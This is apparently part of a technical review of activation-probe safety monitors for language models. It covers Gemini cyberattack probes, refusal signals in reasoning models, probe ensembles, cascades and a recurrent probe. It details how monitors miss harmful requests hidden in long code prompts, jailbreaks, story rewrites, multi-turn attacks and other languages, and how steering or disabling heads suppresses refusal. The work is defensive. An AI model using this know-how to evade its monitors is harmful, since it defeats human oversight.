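A harmful request can also be hidden in a single very long prompt, such as one that contains the source code of several programs. Google's Gemini models accept about a million tokens at once, so a request of fifty tokens can make up less than a ten-thousandth of the input. A monitor could miss it for two reasons. The long context might change the activations at the request's tokens. Or those activations might stay the same, and the probe might lose the signal during pooling, which combines the scores of many tokens into one score for the prompt.

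### Gemini probes on short and long prompts

János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the most detailed test of this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation prompts. They set the threshold on those prompts, which were all short, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

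Each long test prompt was a short request surrounded by code from public repositories. Harmful requests came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts were ordinary coding questions with the same kind of padding, and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other tests used conversations that escalate towards an attack, short attacks modified with publicly known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

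The probes differ mainly in how they pool the token scores:

- The averaged linear probe gives every token the same weight.
- The smoothed-maximum probe takes a linear probe trained in the same way, computes a running average of its token scores and uses the highest value.
- The attention probe computes a weighted average, with weights learned in training.
- The rolling-window probe computes such weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The team selected this design for further tests.
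- The maximum probes have several scoring heads. Each head contributes its highest token score, and the probe adds these up.

The table shows the percentage of attacks each probe missed and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless long prompts it flagged.

| Probe | Short | Multi-turn | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as stories | Long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 13.69 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
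| Linear, smoothed maximum | 11.37 | 5.41 | 2.95 | 14.15 | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Rolling window | 8.58 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Maximum, 10 heads | 15.31 | 30.50 | 5.17 | 44.78 | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51 | 20.85 | 7.61 | 38.52 | 0.0 | 82.14 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40 | 29.34 | 3.33 | 35.50 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

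The attention probe and the rolling-window probe perform almost equally well on short attacks, but the attention probe misses 87.88% of attacks in long prompts, while the rolling-window probe misses 3.03%. These percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the rolling-window probe missed seven. With so few misses, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 6%.

The rolling window solves the length problem, but it still misses 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, about as many as the attention probe. It also misses a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, though 41 training examples may be too few. The smoothed-maximum probe looks much better on both, but it also flags 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so part of its advantage comes from flagging more inputs, harmful or not.

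### How averaging hides a request

Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 4, every harmless token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt with 900,000 harmless tokens, the average score is

(50 × 4 − 900,000 × 1) / 900,050 ≈ −0.9997.

An entirely harmless prompt would score −1, so the request barely changes the average. The request contributes 200 points in total, so just 200 harmless tokens, less than a page of text, are enough to bring the average down to the threshold. This may be one reason the averaged linear probe misses so many jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, which also surround a request with other text.

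An attention probe can compensate by giving harmful tokens more weight. If each counts k times as much as a harmless token, the average reaches the threshold when 200 × k equals the number of harmless tokens, so k must be 5 for 1,000 harmless tokens and 4,500 for 900,000. The training prompts were short, so training didn't require such extreme weights. A ten-token window inside the request averages 4 however long the rest of the prompt is.

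### How the maximum causes false alarms

Taking the highest token score also finds the request, because that score is 4 with or without the padding. But a long prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score highly by accident. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false spike, and the spikes are independent, the chance of at least one among 900,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%.

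The chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt, but it rises with prompt length, so a threshold that looks safe on short prompts can be useless on long ones. To keep false alarms at 1% in the long prompts, the chance of a spike would have to be about one in 90 million per token.

The maximum probe with 20 heads flagged 1.12% of the short harmless prompts from ordinary traffic but 82.14% of the long ones. With 10 heads, the rate rose from 0.3% to 7.76%. More heads may create more opportunities for a spike, but the gap between the two versions could partly be luck, because the maximum probes' results varied a lot between random starting points. False spikes in real code are probably not independent, since a repository of security tools would contain many more of them than a repository for a photo gallery.

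A rolling window reduces the problem by averaging an isolated spike with the scores around it. With equal weights, one token at 4 and nine at −1 average −0.5, which is below the threshold. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for chemical and biological weapons often reacted to a few technical terms in harmless discussions. They therefore trained a probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring windows and penalised uneven scores in harmless texts. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier designs. However, the windows overlap, so one large enough spike could still raise all eight.

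No pooling method is best for every kind of text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested detectors on texts of at most 512 tokens, where reading only the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for taking the maximum and 0.853 for averaging all tokens.

Developers can also train probes directly on long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues did this with the attention probe, it missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long prompts. But training took 22 times the resources, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. The attention probe did only slightly better than the rolling-window probe, scoring 2.38% against 2.64% on the team's overall weighted error. An automated search over about 2,500 probe designs found one that also relied on a kind of maximum and scored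 2.53% without training on long prompts.

A recurrent probe keeps a small summary of the text so far and updates it at every token, so it can learn what to remember instead of relying on a fixed pooling rule. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes such a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The team split long records of AI agents at work into chunks and labelled each chunk separately, so that a harmful request and the refusal after it could have different labels. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless validation records. The training data included long records, so this result doesn't show how well a recurrent probe trained only on short inputs would work on long ones.

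### Lost in pooling or lost in the model?

The Gemini results suggest that most of the averaged probe's failure comes from pooling. The two linear probes learned their token scores in the same way but combined them differently. The averaged probe flagged under 1% of the long attacks and 0.5% of the harmless long prompts. The smoothed maximum flagged 98% of the attacks and 13.55% of the harmless prompts. So the token scores still had enough information to separate most attacks from harmless prompts.

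Language models also process text from left to right, so when the request comes at the very start, its activations can't depend on the code that follows and are the same as in a short prompt. The averaged probe caught only about two of the 231 long attacks. Unless very few of those attacks began with the request, the probe must have missed many requests whose activations had not changed.

Researchers can't tell from the error rates whether the harm signal weakens when the request comes after the code, because a maximum probe would still detect the request if its tokens scored 2 instead of 4. They would have to compare the token scores for the same requests with and without preceding code, using both harmful and harmless requests. Husieva and Alvarez included a similar control, with harmless filler turns, but only in conversations of up to ten turns.

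Better pooling also has limits when activations change across many tokens. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on prompts with ordinary typos. Combining several token positions limited the accuracy loss to half a percentage point when the disturbance was local. When the disturbance was spread over many tokens, accuracy fell by about 3.8 points even with attention or maximum pooling.

Behavioural evidence suggests that length affects the model as well as the probe. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), the agent that refused least often without padding refused nearly 40% of the time after 200,000 tokens of random padding. GPT-5's high refusal rate did not fall as the padding grew. Most agents also became worse at their tasks with longer contexts, so a change in refusal may partly reflect general confusion. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models working with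 images and tools refused harmful requests more reliably when the original request and image appeared again before the final answer. This suggests that intervening tool results weaken the request's influence, but neither study tested whether a probe's scores at the request change.

### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which can put thousands of tokens between the request and the reply. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked a refusal signal through this text. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals of AdvBench requests from ordinary UltraChat answers. They trained it on the last layer's activation at the final token of each example, then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

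In models that often comply with harmful requests, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning. These models included small versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large model. Before the drop, their scores were about as high as those of models that refuse reliably. In the reliable models, the score dropped little or not at all at the end, and in some it rose.

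Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that lower the refusal score at the closing markers. Disabling some of these heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. When they cut the reasoning short and made the models answer immediately, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to contribute to the drop.

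The high scores before the cliff are weaker evidence that the model intended to refuse. A probe trained on AdvBench and UltraChat may partly detect harmful subject matter, and reasoning about a harmful request repeats many of the request's words, so the score could stay high whether or not the model was going to refuse. If so, the cliff resembles the drop that Chowdhury and colleagues found at the start of the response in role-play.

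### An earlier drop, at the first token

Two studies from 2026 look at the start of the reasoning. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary chat models from the same families. They scored each model's activations by how far they extended along refusal vectors taken from the chat models. On harmful prompts, the two kinds of model had fairly similar scores while reading the request. At the first generated token, the score stayed high in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models.

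The drop could largely reflect how each kind of model begins its output. A chat model that refuses starts with an apology, while the reasoning models usually start with "Okay" or "Alright" even when they later refuse, so a low refusal score at that token doesn't rule out a refusal. The first token still affects what follows. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related token such as "Safety" reduced harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. Adding the refusal direction at the same place had a similar effect.

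Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, avoided the problem of borrowed vectors by training probes on each model's own outcomes. They labelled the final answers of four reasoning models as refusals or compliance, and probes on the activation at the first reasoning token predicted these labels with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. A classifier given only the first token itself did little better than chance, so the activation contained much more information than the choice of opening word. Most of this information appeared near the end of the prompt.

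The same study found that refusals and compliance were easiest to tell apart at the beginning and end of the reasoning, with a "refusal valley" in between. This valley is compatible with the high scores that Yin and colleagues found in the middle, because the two studies measured different things. If traces that end in refusal and traces that end in compliance both discuss a harmful request, both can score high on a fixed probe and still be hard to tell apart. Like the silhouette scores for different languages, the measure behind the valley also falls when activations vary more in ways unrelated to refusal. This probably happens in the middle of a trace, where the reasoning covers many subjects.

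### How much can the reasoning change?

Ri and colleagues tested whether later reasoning changes the outcome by cutting traces off at different points and sampling eight answers from each. They measured variation as 4q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of answers that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about the value for a 95-to-5 split. Some traces swung between arguments for refusing and for complying, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no significant effect on the answer.

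*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* finds a larger role for the reasoning. The experiment sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied considerably less once the chain was fixed. In the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence of the chain sometimes determined whether the model refused. For one request about identity theft, the model refused every time its reasoning opened by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it, and complied nearly every time the opening said "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome settled more gradually.

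The choice of prompts can explain most of the disagreement. The sentence-by-sentence analysis used only prompts where different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, and for many of them there was probably little doubt about whether the model would refuse. A probe at the end of the prompt can therefore predict refusal fairly well overall but still fail on borderline requests, where the outcome depends on the reasoning.

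The reasoning text can also preserve a refusal when someone changes the activations. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that the same Llama model refused and steered its activations against the refusal direction while varying what happened to the reasoning.

| Steering against refusal | Reasoning | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
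| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

With its original reasoning in place, the model refused most requests despite the steering, presumably because later tokens could attend to the arguments for refusing and restore the signal. Given compliant reasoning, the model complied in about half the cases without any steering. The steering results are the best across layers, and the experiment covers only one model. The results still fit the finding in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that removing one refusal direction works less reliably in reasoning models than in chat models, and usually lowers their performance on ordinary reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%.

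Length alone may also weaken the signal. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that as Qwen3-14B's reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the component along the refusal direction shrank for harmful instructions but hardly changed for harmless ones. The two kinds of instruction therefore became less separated along that direction, and better pooling would not restore the component at the measured token.

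### Probes that read the whole chain

A monitor can also follow the reasoning as the model writes it. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven reasoning models to predict from the prompt and the reasoning whether the final answer would be harmful. Reading only the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.72, while averaging over tokens gave 0.913 and taking the maximum gave 0.925. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single-token scores changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on which token was read.

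Averaging worked here although it failed on Gemini's long prompts. This is probably because a chain of thought about a harmful request deals with that request throughout, whereas each long prompt contained one short request among unrelated code. Averaging might fail again if most of a chain of thought were about a harmless puzzle.

Pooling didn't make these probes robust to new data. On Gemma-4-12B, a maximum-pooled probe trained on the WildGuardMix prompt collection had an AUROC of 0.31 on another collection, Aegis. Chrabąszcz and colleagues still got useful information from the probe's scores by training a second classifier on how those scores rose and fell over the prompt and the reasoning. This classifier's AUROC on Aegis was 0.80 with training data from WildGuardMix and 0.93 with training data from Aegis itself.

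## What does this mean for a monitor that relies on one probe?

A developer who had tested that Gemma probe only on WildGuardMix prompts would not have known that it ranked Aegis prompts worse than chance. The operator of a running monitor has even less information, because live traffic is unlabeled. Users complain about false alarms, but a harmful request that the probe misses looks like any other conversation.

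### What the operator would see

The probe from the opening example has an average score of 4 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, with a threshold of 2. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million prompts the monitor raises about 22,700 false alarms and catches 98 of the 100 harmful prompts.

If a new language halves the separation, the monitor catches only 50 of them. The total number of alarms falls by just 48, which is hard to notice because the total has a standard deviation of about 150. A 60° rotation would be equally hard to notice. A constant shift of −2 also cuts the catches to 50, but false alarms fall to about 30, so an operator who counts alarms by language would notice at once.

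| Change | Sign in live traffic | New threshold | Refitted direction | More varied training data | Test before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Alarms nearly stop, or multiply | Fixes it | Unnecessary | Usually helps | Errors rise but AUROC holds |
| Smaller separation | Often none | Helps a little | No help at this layer and token | Little help | AUROC falls and a new probe doesn't restore it |
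| Rotation | Often none | Helps a little | Fixes it | Helps if the angle is moderate | AUROC falls and a new probe restores it |
| Decoupling | The model answers requests that the probe flags | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | No help | Compare the probe's alarms with the model's replies |
| Dilution in a long prompt | Few alarms on long prompts | Little help | Change the pooling instead | Helps, at a high training cost | Pad the same requests and compare token scores with the pooled score |

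Because nearly all prompts are harmless, an operator can correct a constant shift without labels by setting each language's threshold at the score that 2.3% of its prompts exceed. This doesn't correct a rotation or a loss of separation, and it may make them harder to notice, since every language then has the same alarm rate. The monitor also has to recognise the context. Software can identify a language or count tokens, but role-play has no clear boundary. A change in what users ask about can move the scores too, as Tsatsos found when he switched benchmarks.

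### Finding the cause before deployment

The tests in the table require the same harmful and harmless requests in every language and format, with errors counted separately for each setting. A developer who refits the probe should fit it on half of the requests from a setting and test it on the other half. If the AUROC doesn't recover, the signal may be weak at that layer and token, or there may have been too few examples to fit several thousand weights. To check, the developer can fit an English probe on the same number of examples. If that probe works well, a shortage of data is a less likely explanation.

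The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones, because the English probes that did poorly in Swahili on similarly worded prompts would have passed an easier comparison.

Each setting also needs enough harmful prompts to measure the probe's miss rate. If a probe misses none of 59 harmful prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts, again with no misses. Ten languages and five formats make 50 settings, so showing a miss rate below 5% in each takes 2,950 harmful prompts, and more if the probe misses any.

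### When more varied training data helps

Developers don't necessarily need a separate probe for each context. Suppose the separation is 4 in both English and another language, but the two directions are 60° apart. A probe halfway between them is 30° from each, so it keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation in both. With the best threshold, it misses 4.2% of harmful prompts in each language, compared with 2.3% for a dedicated probe. Training on both languages can also make the probe insensitive to a constant shift between them, by making its weights perpendicular to the shift. This works only if the shift doesn't lie along the harm direction.

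A single linear probe has to compromise more as the number of contexts with different directions grows. If ten contexts had directions at right angles to one another, a probe that served them all equally would keep only 1/√10, or 32%, of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, and would miss about 26% of harmful prompts. The developer would then need several probes or a nonlinear one.

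*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* gives direct evidence that varied training data helps. The Reflection AI team trained one version of the Iris Cyber Probe, its recurrent probe for Beam, only on conversations from its own automated attack campaign. It trained another on a mixture of campaign, deployment and vendor data, with slightly fewer labelled chunks (about 316,000 instead of 325,000). A chunk is a stretch of conversation that contains one request, action or explanation.

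The mixture raised the partial AUROC on deployment and vendor conversations from 0.698 to 0.836. This measure counts only false alarm rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score on campaign conversations fell only from 0.937 to 0.930. A simpler probe without memory, trained on the mixed data, scored 0.774 on the deployment and vendor conversations. The more elaborate probe trained on the campaign alone scored 0.698, so training data mattered more than probe design in this comparison.

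### How an overall score hides a failure

Suppose a probe misses 2% of harmful prompts in English and 50% in Amharic, and Amharic makes up 2% of the harmful prompts in a test set. The overall miss rate is

0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 3%.

This looks like a small loss of accuracy, although the monitor is close to useless in Amharic.

In the Gemini experiments, the attention probe had an overall weighted error of 3.53%, slightly better than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model that classified the prompts by reading their text. Yet the probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. Its overall error stayed low despite these misses because the metric gives heavy weight to false alarms in ordinary traffic.

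False alarms can vary just as much. The Reflection AI team set two thresholds for Iris, one for user requests and one for the model's output, so that Iris would flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. The table shows how the same thresholds worked on each source of test conversations. Gray Swan and Handshake are outside companies that supplied data.

| Source | Harmful conversations detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
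|---|---|---|
| All sources | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Automated campaign | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 98.1% | 9.6% |

The Gray Swan figure for harmless conversations is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. In a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, Iris flagged 0.56%. An operator who knew only the overall rate of 5.4% could be wrong by a factor of almost ten for the coding sessions, and perhaps by a factor of three or four for the Gray Swan conversations.

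### Why refusal and harmfulness probes miss different inputs

A monitor adds protection only on harmful requests that the model answers. Suppose a model answers 10% of attacks and a monitor misses 20% of all attacks. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the model's behaviour, 2% of attacks get past both. But a refusal probe tends to give low scores to the attacks that the model is about to answer. If all of those are among the 20% that the probe misses, 10% of attacks succeed, as many as without a monitor.

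A harmfulness probe at the request position fails for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar language or format, or a short message whose harm lies earlier in the conversation. It can still detect a harmful request when the model complies, as Latent Guard often did. Its false alarms may be worse, though, because it can block requests that the model would have answered well. Many of the harmless requests that a refusal probe flags are ones the model would have declined anyway.

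A developer should therefore measure misses among the attacks that succeed against the unmonitored model. The Reflection AI team did this with recorded attacks on Beam by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts. Iris flagged 1,171 of these successes before the answer began and another 24 during it. Blocking them would have reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Iris missed at least one success for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours that Shade attempted. Attackers can adapt to a monitor, so results on recorded attacks probably understate the risk.

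### Combining two probes

Suppose two probes each miss 20% of harmful requests, and the monitor raises an alarm if either one responds. A request now gets through only if both probes miss it. If p is each probe's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the combined miss rate is

p² + ρ p(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

If the two probes' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the pair misses 4%. If both probes depend on the same signal, a change of context that weakens it may make them miss the same requests. In that case, ρ is 1 and the pair misses 20%, the same as one probe.

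A shared weakness in one language can create much of this correlation. Suppose a quarter of the harmful requests are in a language where each probe misses 65%, and each misses only 5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is still 20% per probe. Even if their errors are independent within each language, the pair misses

0.25 × 0.65² + 0.75 × 0.05² ≈ 10.7%.

False alarms add up as well. If each probe flags 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, the pair flags 1.99%. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, the operator has to raise both thresholds, which makes each probe miss more harmful requests. If scores follow a bell curve, a probe that misses 20% of harmful requests at a false alarm rate of 1% misses about 28% at 0.5%.

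The operator could also average the two scores and use a single threshold. The table gives the share of harmful requests missed when each arrangement flags 1% of harmless requests, assuming the two probes' errors are independent. In the last column, one of the probes no longer separates harmful from harmless requests at all.

| Arrangement | Both probes work | One probe has failed |
|---|---|---|
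| One probe alone | 20% | 20% or 99% |
| Alarm if either score is high | 8% | 28% |
| Alarm if the average is high | 2% | 53% |

Averaging the two probes' scores is better when both still carry information, but flagging an input if either probe fires is safer when a context can disable one of them, as the DAN persona did to the refusal signal and PAIR did to the harm signal. Two probes on the same layer and token are likely to fail together, so a second probe is more useful at a different position or on a different kind of input.

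*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared such combinations on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It used a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and two text classifiers, which are separate language models trained to label exchanges as harmful or harmless. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the larger classifier's scores was lower than the rank correlation between the two text classifiers' scores. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers, and used less compute. The team chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes every pair look somewhat better, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier. The experiment doesn't show whether the errors of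 these two would differ as much in a new language.

### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

In a cascade, a probe that uses little compute checks everything, and a classifier that uses more compute checks only some of it. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. It accepts prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a language model, which decides alone. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is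 stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, probably because Flash has its own weaknesses. It missed fewer attacks rewritten as stories than the selected probe did (21% compared with 42%) and fewer multi-turn attacks (14% compared with 26%). But it missed more known jailbreaks (8.7% compared with 2.4%) and flagged more short harmless security questions (14% compared with 7%).

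Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* handles doubtful cases differently. A linear probe scores each exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

During a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the text classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares the full system with three earlier systems that used only text classifiers. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

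| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refused in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

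Computation fell by a factor of about 40 compared with the single exchange classifier. The security gain is less certain because serious vulnerabilities are rare. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. But in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack on the newest system got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

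A cascade can tolerate a larger shift than a lone probe because its first threshold can be much lower. In the running example, a lone probe that may flag only 0.05% of harmless prompts needs a threshold of 3.29. It misses 24% of harmful prompts, and 90% after a constant shift of −2. A probe that may pass 5.5% of prompts to a second stage can use a threshold of 1.6. It fails to escalate only 0.8% of harmful prompts, and 34% after the same shift. The cascade's total miss rate also includes harmful prompts that the probe escalates but the text classifier misses.

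The first probe can still be a single point of failure, since the text classifier never receives exchanges that the probe scores too low. In Anthropic's design, a shift also affects the final score of exchanges that do reach the text classifier. If the probe's score drops by 2, the final score drops by 1.1, regardless of the text classifier's output. A simple check would be to also send the text classifier a small random sample of low-scoring exchanges from each language and format.

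Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on activations from every layer so that it would depend less on any single one. Probes that used fewer layers consistently missed more attacks. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token would not trigger an alarm.

Their training method also deals with harm that appears late. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless text, and only one may turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning towards 50%, because the label describes the whole exchange. The team instead weighted the error at each token t by

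w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the smoothed score and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A harmless beginning with a low score then has little weight, so the probe can score it as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm has a large weight and a large penalty.

### A probe that remembers the conversation

The Iris Cyber Probe uses a variant of this weighting, but it also has a memory of 128 numbers. A small recurrent network called a minGRU updates them from the activations at one layer of Beam. For each number, the rule is

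m_t = (1 − g_t) m_{t−1} + g_t c_t,

where m is the stored value, c is a candidate computed from the current token, and the gate g is between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 preserves the memory, while a gate near 1 overwrites it. The probe can therefore learn to remember a harmful purpose through several innocuous messages and to lower its score once the model refuses.

The team compared this design with several others, holding each to the same 5% limit on false alarms in the validation data. The text monitor was Kimi K3, a large open model that received the misuse policy and judged each chunk in a single call.

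| Monitor | Memory | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged | Partial AUROC, chunks | Harmful conversations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (minGRU) | Recurrent | 93.1% | 10.8% | 0.884 | 94.1% |
| Mamba-2 | Recurrent | 93.3% | 12.1% | 0.878 | 94.7% |
| Global attention | Looks back at all earlier tokens | 95.5% | 16.0% | 0.871 | 94.8% |
| Small neural network | None | 83.3% | 8.7% | 0.835 | 92.7% |
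| Fixed-query attention | Running weighted average | 88.4% | 16.7% | 0.786 | 93.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Reads the earlier text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 0.781 | 92.6% |

Iris detected about ten percentage points more harmful chunks than the probe without memory, both in user requests and in the model's own output. It also flagged more harmless chunks, but the partial AUROC shows that the gain didn't come only from a lower threshold. Another type of memory, a running weighted average, had a lower partial AUROC than no memory, perhaps because it reacts slowly when a conversation changes direction.

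Iris scored 93.1% and Kimi K3 72.7%, mostly because Iris was better at locating harm within a conversation. When they judged whole conversations, the scores were 94.1% and 92.6%. Iris also had the advantage of training on about a million chunks labelled by the same automated procedure that labelled the test set, while Kimi K3 had only the written policy. However, many of the apparent false alarms that the team inspected by hand seemed to contain harm that the procedure had missed.

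Locating harm precisely requires labels for individual chunks of a conversation. In a matched comparison, training on chunk labels gave a partial AUROC of 0.900 for requests, while training on one label per conversation gave 0.641. For detecting harm anywhere in a conversation, the single label did slightly better (0.958 compared with 0.947). An operator who wants to stop a particular action therefore needs chunk labels, but an operator who only wants to send suspicious conversations to a reviewer might not need them.

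Even with chunk labels, the alarm can come late. Of 2,828 harmful conversations, Iris raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865 and after it in 795. It raised no alarm in the other 168.

Memory adds little computation, but the alarm still has to arrive before the text reaches the user. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on one of Beam's own processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a separate processor reduced the loss to 0.6%.

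### The case for a simple probe

A linear probe takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. In earlier work, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra compute.

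Relying on one probe can cause only a small loss of accuracy on familiar inputs. When Cunningham and colleagues set both monitors to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, their linear probe stopped nearly as many weapons-related attacks as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The team had trained the probe on the same subject, but not on any exchanges from these attackers.

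Memory also matters less for short inputs. On isolated cybersecurity requests, the Reflection AI team measured a partial AUROC of 0.867 for Iris and 0.866 for the probe without memory. All three text monitors scored somewhat higher, at 0.877 to 0.893. When trained on only 10,000 labelled chunks, the designs with and without memory performed about equally well even on long conversations, so a developer with little data may gain nothing from the more complex design.

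A design without memory doesn't necessarily need less computation. The version that performed best in validation used a wider first layer than Iris and needed about 1.3 million operations per token, compared with 0.7 million for Iris. The best design for familiar data may also perform poorly on other data. The attention probe that failed on Gemini's long prompts did very well on public datasets where the training and test prompts came from the same source.
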